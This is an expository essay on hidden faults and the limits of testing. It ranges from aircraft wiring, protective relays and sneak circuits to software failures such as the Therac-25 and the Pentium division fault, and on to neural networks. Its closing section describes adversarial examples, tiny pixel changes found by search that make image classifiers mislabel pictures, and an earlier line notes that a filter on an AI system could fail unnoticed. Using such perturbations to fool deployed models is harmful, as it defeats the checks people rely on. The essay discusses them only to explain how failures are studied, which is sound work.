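A wire with a hole in its insulation can pass both tests because dry air is also an insulator, withstanding roughly 3,000 volts per millimetre. A patch of bare copper a quarter of an inch from the nearest metal therefore shows no leak at 500 volts and no spark at 1,460. It becomes dangerous when vibration swings the wire against the metal or water bridges the gap.

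Water caused seven fires on one model of regional jet, six of them between October 2005 and March 2006. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) discussed them in a rule on aircraft wiring, *Enhanced Airworthiness Program for Airplane Systems/Fuel Tank Safety* (2007). In each case, moisture short-circuited the terminals of the same component, an electrical switch under the floor beneath the captain's seat. Two of the aircraft temporarily lost all their flight displays. Moisture also speeds up the decay of wiring, as do vibration, mechanical stress and changes in temperature, according to an earlier FAA plan, *Enhanced Airworthiness Program for Airplane Systems* (2001).

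Other faults appear only when a circuit carries its normal current. A loose joint with a resistance of 0.1 ohm barely affects a continuity test, in which an electrician passes a small current through a wire to check that it is unbroken. The heat from the joint equals the square of the current times the resistance, so it gives off 0.004 watt at a test current of 0.2 ampere but 22.5 watts at 15 amperes. That much heat in one small spot may char whatever is next to it. Measuring the insulation would not reveal the joint either, because the current is flowing where it should.

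Investigators can sometimes reproduce the missing conditions. On July 17, 1996, a Boeing 747 flying as TWA Flight 800 exploded in midair, killing all 230 people on board. The most likely explanation was that a wiring failure had let a spark into a fuel tank. Swaim, who led the investigation's aircraft systems group, reported that it had found damaged insulation, fluid stains and metal shavings among wires. The National Transportation Safety Board then hired a laboratory to test wire from a retired 747 by exposing it to shavings, water and lavatory fluid. The results ranged from faint sparks to strong arcing, an electric discharge through air that can be hot enough to melt copper.

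A mechanic looking for an intermittent fault rarely has such a list of possible causes. The aircraft that malfunctioned in flight is now parked in a hangar, perhaps dry, with most of its equipment off. According to *Ageing Aircraft*, an article on aircraft wiring, equipment that tests live wires in flight can detect intermittent faults that mechanics cannot locate on the ground.

### The wiring of six retired airliners

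In 1998 an MD-11 airliner crashed into the Atlantic after a fire on board, killing 229 people. Investigators could not establish the exact cause, but they found copper that had melted and set again near where the fire had probably begun. The FAA set up an advisory committee on ageing aircraft systems the following year. Its chairman, Hollinger (2005), reported in *ATSRAC* that inspectors had examined the wiring of 81 aircraft without disturbing it. They recorded 3,372 discrepancies and classed 182 as potential hazards or frequent problems.

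The inspectors could not see the wires inside a bundle, so a second team examined six retired airliners: two DC-9s, a DC-10, an L-1011, a Boeing 747 and an Airbus A300. The team inspected the wiring in place, first by eye and then with instruments, and removed samples for 25 laboratory tests.

The visual inspection found nearly 1,000 questionable conditions, according to AviationPros' *The Effects of Old Age*, which mentions only four of the aircraft. Instruments and laboratory tests found many more. Aviation Today's *Product Focus Wire and Cable* (2003) reports hundreds of insulation breaches, with some in every aircraft. One DC-9 averaged 3.5 breaches per 1,000 feet of wire and the other about 0.5, so the model of aircraft was a poor guide to the condition of its wiring. The team concluded in its intrusive inspection report (2000) that visual inspection probably could not detect cracks,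 separating layers or deteriorated repairs.

It is less certain how much visual inspection misses. Aviation Today estimated that it may find a third of the breaches or fewer, but did not explain the figure. A space shuttle review team said the success rate might be below 70% even under ideal conditions, and wanted someone to measure it properly. *Wire Inspection Technologies Under Development at NASA Langley Research Center*, by Cramer, Madaras and colleagues, quotes the team's figure. Neither estimate comes from a trial like the one in which Air Force technicians searched for cracks of known size.

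It is also hard to tell from the laboratory results how dangerous the breaches were. Mark Brown, whose company specialized in wire inspection technology, calculated that a large airliner with 150 miles of wire might have between 350 and more than 3,000 breaches. The range is rough because the team had chosen particular types of wire and parts of the aircraft. The six airliners had flown with their breaches until they were retired. A breach is a defect that leads to a failure only when moisture, movement or a stray piece of metal acts on it.

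A more thorough inspection can damage the wiring. Old wire is stiff, and Cramer and colleagues warn that taking a bundle apart may damage it. In its 2007 rule, the FAA told manufacturers to avoid duplicate inspections because repeatedly moving and flexing wires ages them faster. NASA's researchers tried to measure the insulation without opening the bundle. They clipped ultrasonic transducers to individual wires and timed waves travelling along them. The waves travelled 400 to 500 metres per second faster in wires damaged by a short time in a hot oven, probably because the insulation had stiffened. This method could show how much the insulation has aged, but not whether a loose wire will touch something in flight.

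### Interrupting the arc

About five seconds after liftoff on the shuttle mission STS-93, a chafed wire arced and the voltage dropped. Two of the three main engines each lost one of their two controllers. The remaining controllers kept the engines running, and the shuttle reached orbit. Where there is no backup, engineers can fit a device that cuts the power when an arc starts.

An ordinary circuit breaker is poor at detecting arcs. It opens when too much current flows for too long, but an arc at a loose joint can carry no more current than the appliance draws. If a heater draws 5 amperes, the joint can arc inside the wall without tripping a 15-ampere breaker. An arc between two damaged wires may draw far more current, but often in bursts too short to heat the breaker enough to trip it.

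The electronics in an arc-fault interrupter monitor the shape of the current as well as its size. In the United States, mains voltage passes through zero 120 times a second. An arc tends to go out near each zero and strike again as the voltage rises, which leaves flat stretches in the current and adds high-frequency noise. The interrupter detects these signs and opens the circuit if enough of them occur close together. In one UL test, it must do so if eight half-cycles of arcing occur within half a second. The US National Electrical Code's first requirement for these devices took effect in 2002 and covered the bedrooms of new homes. Hollinger listed arc-fault breakers for aircraft among his committee's recommendations to the FAA.

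An arc-fault circuit interrupter works whether a nail, a mouse or old age damaged the wire, so nobody has to find the cause in advance. But it acts only after arcing has begun, and it can miss a joint that glows without arcing. It can also trip on the normal sparking of a vacuum cleaner's motor, and an owner who tires of false alarms may replace it with an ordinary breaker.

### Failures that nobody notices until a demand

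If the electronics in an arc-fault interrupter stop working, the lights may stay on, so the household has no reason to suspect a problem. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines addressed such failures in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report for the US Department of Defense that shaped later maintenance planning. For each part, they asked whether the crew would notice its failure during normal duties. If not, the part has a hidden function, and the loss of that function is a hidden failure.

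Some hidden functions are active all the time. A fire detector monitors an engine throughout the flight, but the crew can't tell a failed detector from a working one when there is no fire, because both are silent. Other hidden functions are idle until needed, such as a fire extinguisher that does nothing until someone releases it. A broken extinguisher leads to disaster only if a fire follows, so Nowlan and Heap treated the danger as one of multiple failures. They prescribed a scheduled "failure-finding" task, in which a mechanic checks whether the device still works.

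A long period without incident is therefore weak evidence that a protective device works. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, operators at an Ohio utility worked for more than an hour without knowing that their alarm system had stopped. A filter on an AI system could likewise fail unnoticed during a day of harmless requests.

A protective relay on a power grid measures the current and voltage on a line and orders a circuit breaker to open if it detects a short circuit. A relay can have a hidden failure, which Arun Phadke and James Thorp describe in *Expose Hidden Failures to Prevent Cascading Outages* (1996) as a permanent defect that makes the relay disconnect sound equipment when something else on the grid goes wrong.

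One common scheme uses a relay at each end of a line. The near relay can detect a short circuit on its own line and some way beyond, but it cannot always distinguish a fault just before the far end from one just past it. The far relay can detect the fault's direction. If the fault is beyond the line, the far relay sends a blocking signal, and the near relay keeps its breaker closed. If no signal arrives, the near relay disconnects the line.

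Suppose the transmitter at the far end is dead. The defect has no effect in normal operation and shows only when a fault occurs on the next line. The near relay then receives no blocking signal and disconnects a healthy line, just when the network has lost another one. The remaining lines must carry the extra load, and more of them may disconnect. A short circuit on the line itself does not expose the defect, because both relays correctly disconnect the line and no blocking signal is needed. In reviews of major disturbances on the North American grid, relays played some part in roughly three-quarters of cases, though this loose category does not show how many relays were defective.

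Phadke and Thorp proposed mapping, for each hidden defect, the part of the network where a fault would expose it. Engineers could then concentrate on the relays whose mistakes would do the most damage, though they would still not know which relays were defective.

### How often to test an idle device

Suppose a protective device fails at a constant rate of λ times a year. A mechanic tests it every τ years and immediately repairs it if it has failed. By the time t years have passed since the last test, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The chance rises in almost a straight line, from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. Its average is half the final value:

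average unavailability ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2.

If the device fails 0.02 times a year and the mechanic tests it yearly, its average unavailability is about 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or 1%. It has about a 2% chance of failing in a given year and, if it does, stays out of order for six months on average. Quarterly tests reduce the unavailability to about 0.02 × 0.25 ÷ 2, or 0.25%. If a fire breaks out once every ten years, the device will be out of order during a fire about once in 1,000 years with yearly tests and once in 4,000 with quarterly ones.

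Assuming a constant failure rate is often reasonable. In the airline data that Nowlan and Heap studied, 89% of item types showed no pronounced wear-out period. The formula also assumes that fires are no more likely when the device is broken, which may be false if flooding or neglect causes both the fire and the failure.

A more serious problem is that a test may not check everything the device has to do. Pressing the test button on an arc-fault interrupter shows that the contacts open when the electronics receive an imitation signal, but not that the device would recognize a real arc. Suppose devices fail at a rate of 0.02 per year, a test detects 90% of failures, and the other 10% last until the device is replaced after ten years. With yearly tests, the detectable failures add 0.9% to the average unavailability and the undetectable ones add 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2, or 1%, for a total of 1.9%.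 Quarterly tests lower the total only to about 1.2%. Repeating the same test more often cannot bring it below 1%, just as repeated visual inspections cannot find cracks hidden under a lap joint.

Testing can also make the device unavailable. If each test takes it out of service for four hours while the plant keeps running, weekly testing makes it unavailable for 4 of every 168 hours, or 2.4% of the time, which is more than its total unavailability with yearly testing. If d is the length of the test in years, total unavailability is about λτ/2 + d/τ. It is lowest when the test interval τ is √(2d/λ), or about 11 weeks in this example.

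A second device greatly reduces the time without protection, but testing both on the same day makes the benefit slightly smaller. If each device is unavailable 1% of the time and they fail independently, multiplying gives a 0.01% chance that both are out of order. But if the mechanic tests them on the same day each year, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. With failure rate λ and test interval τ, the average of (λt)² over the interval is (λτ)²/3, or 0.0133%. Testing them six months apart lowers this to about 0.0083%.

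### Sneak circuits

Failure-finding tests check for parts that have stopped working, but a system can also fail when every part works as its designer intended. On November 21, 1960, NASA tried to launch an unmanned Redstone rocket for its Mercury programme. The rocket rose about four inches, its engine shut down, and it settled back onto the pad. Two electrical plugs connecting it to the ground had pulled out in the wrong order, about 29 milliseconds apart. In that interval, current that had lost its usual return path flowed through the relay that stops the engine.

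Engineers call such an unwanted path a sneak circuit. In a simplified car, for example, the ignition switch feeds a wire that supplies the radio and, through a switch on the brake pedal, the brake lamps. The hazard flasher uses the same lamps but takes its power directly from the battery, so it works with the ignition off. Suppose the driver presses the brake while the ignition is off, the radio is switched on and the hazard lights are flashing. The pedal switch then connects the lamps to the radio's supply wire. Current from the flasher runs backwards through that switch to the radio, which turns on and off with the lamps.

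Examining the switches, the lamps and the radio would reveal nothing, because all of them work. The four switches have 16 combinations of positions, and only one combination makes the radio play with the ignition off. A tester could try all 16 in a few minutes. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 combinations, even ignoring the order in which someone operates them.

In the late 1960s Boeing developed a systematic way to search for sneak circuits in NASA's spacecraft. Analysts start with the detailed wiring drawings and lists of connections, because simplified diagrams may leave out a wire that forms part of a sneak circuit. They trace the paths between the power supply, the equipment and earth, and use a computer to sort the connections into small networks. They then redraw each network with power at the top and earth at the bottom and compare it with a few basic patterns.

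One pattern looks like the letter H. Two paths run from power to earth, joined by a crossbar that can carry current either way, depending on which switches are closed. The brake-pedal switch in the car is such a crossbar. The analysts have a list of questions for each pattern, such as whether current could reverse or reach a device after its own supply is off. If they find a suspicious path, they work out which switch positions would complete it and whether anyone could set them in practice.

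The analysts start from a possible path and work backwards to its trigger, without trying a million combinations. The drawings have to match the machine, because the search will miss any wire that a mechanic added without recording it. The analysts also have to know what the circuit is for, so they can tell that current shouldn't reach the radio when the diagram shows that it could.

### Few demands, known in advance

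Inspectors of physical equipment were therefore judging responses long before anyone tried to inspect a language model. This was manageable for protective devices because engineers knew the few demands the devices would face, and testers could reproduce them. A power line with three conductors has ten basic kinds of short circuit: three between one conductor and earth, three between two conductors, three between two conductors and earth, and one that joins all three conductors. The distance to the fault and its resistance vary, but they affect the relay only through a few currents and voltages. A technician can disconnect the relay from the line, feed it those currents and voltages from a test set, and check that it operates on one side of a calculated limit and not on the other.

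Aircraft wiring is harder to test because vibration, moisture, stray metal and electrical load can combine in more ways than anyone can reproduce on the ground. Arc-fault interrupters avoid much of this difficulty because they have to recognize only the arc, however the wire was damaged, and a laboratory can produce arcs as often as needed.

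## Software faults that wait for the right input

A computer program usually has far more possible inputs than a protective relay, too many for anyone to test them all. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible input pairs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years.

Programs do not wear out as a boiler plate does when corrosion thins it. Running a program does not change its instructions, and every copy has the same ones. A software fault is a mistake made in designing, writing or changing the program, so it is present from the day that version goes into service. It stays dormant until an input triggers it. If an unchanged program begins to fail after years of good service, the most likely cause is a change in its inputs or in the equipment around it.

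The fault is also a lasting state of the program's text, so a reader can sometimes find it without running the program. In the earlier example of a program that averages a list, someone reading the line that divides by the number of entries can ask what happens if the list is empty.

### Inspecting code by reading it

In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Fagan described how teams at IBM read programs systematically. A typical team had four members: a trained moderator, the designer, the programmer who wrote the code and a tester. They studied the documents before meeting. At the design meeting, one member, usually the programmer, paraphrased the design aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others used checklists to look for errors and left the solutions for later. A second inspection covered the finished code.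 Sessions lasted no more than two hours, because teams found fewer errors after that.

The insurance company Aetna tried the method on a program of 4,439 statements. The two inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, 82% of the total, and later testing found the other 8. No errors appeared in the acceptance test or in the first six months of use. In one case at IBM, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Inspected code also had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code that programmers had reviewed in less formal "walk-throughs". Fagan cautioned that IBM's results could not represent every situation.

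The 82% is a share of the errors found. It leaves out any fault that the readers and testers both missed and that no input reached in six months. Engineers running crack-inspection trials know how many cracks are in the metal, but nobody knew how many faults were in Aetna's program.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how two different software faults led to massive overdoses in Texas and Washington State.

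The cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 radiotherapy machine over two years before its first serious accident, on March 21, 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, then moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electrons. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months after the accident.

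The program took about 8 seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam. It was supposed to check for changes to the prescription during that time, but the fault made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. If the operator changed the mode after that and returned to the bottom of the screen before the 8 seconds were up, another part of the program moved the turntable to the new position, but the beam kept its old settings.

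Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error message the operator had seen. The centre began using it again on April 7. On April 11 the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later. Fritz Hager, the centre's physicist, then worked with her until they could produce the message at will, though he had to practise before he could type fast enough. The next day an AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to hurry. The operator had become faster with experience, which made her more likely to trigger the fault even though nobody had changed the program.

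The second fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the operator prepared a treatment, the program ran through a set-up routine several hundred times, and it checked the turntable's position only if a variable was not zero. The programmer had meant to keep the variable above zero by adding one to it on every pass. But it was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command at that moment, with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient was prescribed 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. AECL's engineers found nothing wrong when they tested the machine, spent a week checking the hardware, and then found the fault by examining the software.

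An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same fault as the one in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students were learning to use it, then not at all for months. Frank Borger, the physicist there, eventually connected this with the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions. Separate electrical circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

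A reader of the Therac-25 program could have seen that something was wrong without knowing that fast typing would trigger a failure. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, several tasks could use the same memory at once, with no real synchronization between them. This allowed a race condition, in which the result depends on which task reaches the shared data first. As with a sneak circuit, an inspector could have started from the dangerous path and worked back to the sequence of keystrokes that would trigger it.

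### The Pentium division fault

The Pentium fault of 1994 was in a processor, but it resembled a software fault because it was a design mistake present in every chip of that version. To divide, the chip looked up each digit of the answer in a table. Five entries that should have held 2 were missing, and the chip read them as zero. Tim Coe and Ping Tak Peter Tang later showed that a division could reach a missing entry only if the divisor, written in binary, began with one of five patterns followed by at least six ones. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the faulty chip gave 1.33374.

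Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the fault while summing the reciprocals of pairs of prime numbers, and spent months ruling out other causes. Intel, which made the chip, estimated that one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong and that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with the chip but also made a competing processor, estimated one error every 24 days. IBM assumed that a user would do more than four million divisions a day, on numbers more likely to reach the missing entries.

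Both calculations used the same table, but the companies disagreed about which numbers people divide and how often. Even perfect knowledge of the chip would not have settled that disagreement. Intel offered free replacements in December 1994 and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

### The alarm software in the 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, an alarm program in Ohio stopped without anyone noticing, and the blackout that followed cut power to 50 million people. The program was part of XA/21, a system that General Electric had supplied to more than 100 utilities. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), a coding error let two processes write to the same data at the same time, and the corrupted data sent the program into an endless loop. The failure occurred only if the processes collided within a few milliseconds, which happened during an unusual combination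 of events and alarms on the grid.

GE's Mike Unum said the system had run for more than three million hours without anything triggering the fault. The utility's staff had seen the alarm program fail before, but in other ways.

Finding the fault took about eight weeks. Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* credits an intensive code audit by GE and a contractor. The Register adds that to reproduce the failure, the team had to slow the program with deliberate delays while feeding it alarms. The delays gave the two processes more time to collide.

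Fagan's 1976 checklist included a relevant question: if a program is changing a queue, can something interrupt it, and if so, does a lock protect the queue? But the alarm program had about a million lines. At Fagan's rate of about 150 lines of systems code an hour, one team would need about 6,700 hours of meetings, or nearly 1,700 working days with two two-hour sessions a day.

Unum doubted that more testing would have revealed the fault. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, replied that makers of critical systems ignored a large body of research on building robust software. The North American Electric Reliability Council's final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), objects to naming the alarm processor as a cause and blames the decisions and omissions of people and organizations. One omission was that the utility had no alarm to warn operators that the alarm program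 itself had stopped.

### How rarely most faults cause failures

Edward Adams of IBM measured how often individual faults caused trouble for customers in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). He used records of nine widely used products to group their faults by the average time in use before each caused a failure. In a typical product, about a third of the faults belonged to the rarest group, which took an average of 5,000 years of use on one machine to cause a failure. If 5,000 customers run the program all the time, such a fault causes about one failure a year among them.

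A small share of the faults caused most of the failures. For one product, Adams put 34.2% of the faults in the group with an average time to failure of 5,000 years, and 1.9% in the two most frequent groups, which averaged about 5 years and 1.6 years. Dividing each group's share of the faults by its average time gives its relative contribution to the failures. The 1.9% caused about two thirds of the failures, and the 34.2% caused less than 1%. Adams concluded that removing a few frequent faults early was worthwhile, but that customers should usually leave the rest alone until they caused trouble, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

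That advice makes sense if all failures are about equally serious, which is untrue of a radiation machine. Adams could also count only faults that had caused at least one failure, so he may have understated the number of rare ones. In the mailing-list post *What do we know about software reliability?*, Jones (2020) calls the data set tiny but one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. IBM had the usage figures because it charged for machine time.

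Rare failures are also hard to repeat. Jim Gray of Tandem Computers studied them in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). Tandem's machines ran important programs as pairs of processes. If one process detected an error and stopped, the other took over and retried the operation. Gray examined 132 software failures in the program that managed printing, and in 131 of them the retry worked. He called faults that disappear on a retry "Heisenbugs", after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and faults that cause the same failure every time "Bohrbugs".

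Gray's proportion does not hold for all software. Subhachandra Chandra and Peter Chen (2000) examined fault reports for a web server, a database and a desktop system, and found that only 5% to 14% of the faults depended on a passing condition such as timing. Users are more likely to report a fault they can repeat, and Tandem had probably removed most repeatable faults from its printing program before Gray looked. Retrying also requires the program to start from a clean state. In Ohio, the backup computer took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later.

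### How many conditions must combine

Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied how many conditions must hold at once for a fault to cause a failure. A failure that occurs whenever the pressure is below 10 requires one condition, while one that occurs only when the volume is also above 300 requires two. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), brings together these counts for four kinds of software.

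| Share of failures explained by at most this many conditions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If failures rarely need more than four conditions, a tester does not have to try every combination of inputs. A panel of 34 on-off switches has 2^34, or about 17 billion, possible settings. But each test sets all 34 switches, so it covers many smaller combinations at once. If the settings are chosen carefully, 33 tests can cover every on-off combination of any three switches, and 85 can cover every combination of any four.

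The tester still has to know which conditions to vary. The Yakima overdose required only two things to coincide, the "set" command and a zero in the counter, but a list of the operator's inputs would not have included the counter. The Tyler fault depended on typing speed, which a tester might not have thought of as an input. The NIST figures also describe accidental faults that had been found and diagnosed, whereas someone who hides a fault on purpose can make it depend on any number of conditions.

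### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in real use. A tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution, and the program handles all of them correctly. The chance of that is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

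If a program passes n tests without failing, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate p is at most about 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. By the same reasoning, an inspector must detect 29 of 29 cracks to show a 90% probability of detection. After 300 clean tests, the tester can conclude that the program fails on at most about 1% of inputs. Showing that it fails on no more than one input in a million takes 2,995,731 clean tests, which would last 35 days at one test a second, or 57 years if a person needs ten minutes to check each result.

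One failure in the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the programmers then fix the fault, the result is a new program, and strictly speaking the tester should start the tests again.

Given this bound, the two safety records above could establish little. At Tyler, 500 patients without a serious accident were compatible with an accident rate of up to 3/500, or one patient in 167. Three million hours without the GE failure were compatible with one failure every million hours. At that rate, 100 utilities running the system continuously would accumulate 876,000 hours a year and have one failure among them about every 14 months.

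Both calculations depend on future use resembling past use. That condition did not hold for the Therac-25, because the operator had become faster at typing. It is also doubtful for the blackout, because the collision was more likely when many alarms arrived together, which is when operators most need an alarm system.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft designers have to meet much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the best-known target is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This figure excludes software faults, but an aircraft that depends on its software needs that software to be about as reliable. By the 3/n rule, showing that the software meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years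 on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to record how the time between failures grows as programmers remove faults, and extrapolate the curve. This takes as long as testing the program directly, because the remaining faults are the ones that testing reaches least often, and at such low failure rates even a few of them take that long to appear.

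Another way to guard against such faults is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that a majority can outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail on one input in 30,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on about one in a billion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm the independence without counting how often versions fail together, which takes as many tests as measuring such a low failure rate directly, far too many to run. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson also found evidence against independence when they gave a million test inputs to 27 versions of a program that students had written separately from the same specification. On 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together, about ten times as many as independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, much as inspectors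 tend to miss the same hard-to-find cracks.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through what a reasonable person should believe. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate λ seems equally plausible. A program with failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so after t clean hours the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λt). Averaged over all the rates, the chance of surviving another s hours is

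∫ e^(−λ(t+s)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s),

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. If s equals t, the answer is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. A message that Jones quotes calls this a useful rule of thumb, though the difficulties grow quickly if a user needs a failure probability below one in 10,000 with high confidence.

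Someone who is confident of a billion hours without failure after testing for a thousand must have been nearly as confident before the test. Prior confidence can have good grounds, such as the developers' record or a simple design, but Littlewood and Strigini found no such evidence strong enough to support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognizes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Estimating failure rates too low to measure by sampling requires a further assumption about how failures become rarer.

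An unsupported safety figure can lead people to overlook a fault. In September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified its machines and claimed that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. That December, more than a year before the fatal overdose in Yakima, a patient there developed a strange striped burn, but the hospital's staff did not suspect the machine. Their physicist later wrote that they had not believed it could malfunction after such an improvement.

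### Why nearby inputs say little about each other

A correct result for one input usually doesn't show that software will handle neighbouring inputs correctly, which makes testing much less informative than it would otherwise be. *Evaluation of Safety-Critical Software* (1990), by David Parnas, John van Schouwen and Shu Po Kwan, explains why. Parnas had advised Canada's nuclear regulator on software for shutting down the reactors at Darlington, Ontario.

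Engineers describe most physical equipment with continuous functions, in which a small change in load produces a small change in response. If a beam bends by 2.0 millimetres under one load and 2.2 under a slightly larger one, it will bend by about 2.1 under a load halfway between. If a boiler passes a test at one high pressure, engineers can infer that it will hold at all lower pressures. They can't make such inferences about a program, because each decision in it can send two neighbouring inputs to different instructions.

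In the Yakima fault, the program checked the turntable on the 255th and 257th passes through the set-up routine but skipped the check on the 256th. The faulty Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,728 correctly but gave the wrong answer when the divisor was 3,145,727. In binary, 3,145,728 is two ones followed by twenty zeros, while 3,145,727 has the long run of ones that leads to a missing table entry.

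Programs with memory are even harder to test because their response depends on earlier inputs as well as the present one, so each test has to be a sequence of inputs. Parnas and his colleagues recommended starting from a known condition and drawing realistic input sequences as long as those that occur in service. A program that runs for months between restarts may therefore need tests that last for months.

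However, jumps between neighbouring inputs occur in specific places, where the program compares two values, where a number outgrows its storage, or where two tasks can interrupt each other. A tester who can read the source code can look for these places and test inputs on both sides of them. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a tester who sees only inputs and outputs.

### Structured testing, proof and simple design

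Many software engineers accept these limits on random testing but deny that safety has to depend on it. In structured testing, they choose inputs by examining the program. For the most critical aircraft software, testers have to show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. A tester who knew that the Yakima counter was one byte would have tried 255, 256 and 257, and those three tests would have done more to expose the fault than thousands of ordinary treatments.

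Similar methods exist for faults triggered by timing. Madanlal Musuvathi and colleagues at Microsoft (2008) built CHESS, a tool that controls the order in which parallel tasks run. It works through the possible orders systematically, starting with those that need few interruptions, and can repeat any order that leads to a failure. After the blackout, GE's engineers had to find a failing order by placing delays by hand. Such tools find many faults that ordinary tests miss, but a clean result covers only the kinds of trigger that the tester thought to vary. It also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the tests are not a sample of real use.

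A proof can cover every input. After the Pentium fault, J Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann proved that the division program in a processor from AMD, Intel's competitor, gives the correctly rounded answer for all the numbers it is meant to handle. A computer checked each step of the proof. Nobody could have tested all those divisions, but arithmetic defines the right answer exactly, and the proof follows the method of division rather than individual numbers.

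Researchers have since proved larger programs correct. Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009) verified seL4, the core of an operating system, which had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof was roughly 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools. The work exposed 144 faults that testing had not found. The researchers assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, worked correctly.

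Such assumptions can fail in practice. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three systems for networked computers whose developers had proved them correct, and found 16 faults. The faults came from mistaken descriptions of what the systems should do, from the verification tools, and from unproved code that connected the systems to the network and to files. None was in the parts the proofs covered. A proof that the Therac-25 program obeyed its specification would have helped little if the specification had not required the beam and the turntable to match.

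Simple design reduces how much anyone has to test or prove. The Therac-20's protective circuits could stop a dangerous beam even if engineers didn't understand the typing fault. In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration demanded a hardware interlock on the Therac-25's turntable as well as corrections to its program. One of the agency's directors wrote that his staff could not find every way the software might fail. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a separate system without software backs up the computers that shut down the reactor, so the designers could aim for the computer system to fail in no more than about one in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support that figure, compared with billions for the aircraft target.

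The reply is convincing for small programs whose requirements people can state exactly, and for dangers that a simple independent device can block. It is weaker for a program like GE's alarm software, which has a million lines and no short description of everything it should do. Structured tests and careful reading remove faults from such a program but don't show how many are left. These methods also depend on code whose parts have a known purpose. AECL's engineers could look up what the Yakima counter was for, but anyone trying to prove something about a neural network has to start from millions of numbers that no programmer chose.

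## Neural networks that fail without a broken part

The programmer of an image classifier writes instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, but no description of a cat. The network learns to recognize cats during training, when a program runs labelled pictures through it, measures how far its answers are from the labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

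If the finished network labels a cat as a truck, a team reading the code line by line, as Fagan's teams did, would find no mistake in the code. The computer also did the arithmetic correctly. A large share of the weights contributed to the wrong label, and the same weights label thousands of other pictures correctly, so nobody can single out one weight as wrong. In the scheme of faults, errors and failures, the fault might be the whole set of weights or a gap in the training pictures. Engineers usually respond by training the network further, which changes weights throughout it and can make previously correct answers wrong.

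### Small changes to a picture

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described one such failure in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network classified correctly and had a computer search for very small pixel changes that would produce a wrong label. People could hardly see the changes, but they caused a leading classifier of the time to label a school bus as an ostrich. Separately trained networks also misclassified many of the altered pictures. Such inputs are now called adversarial examples.

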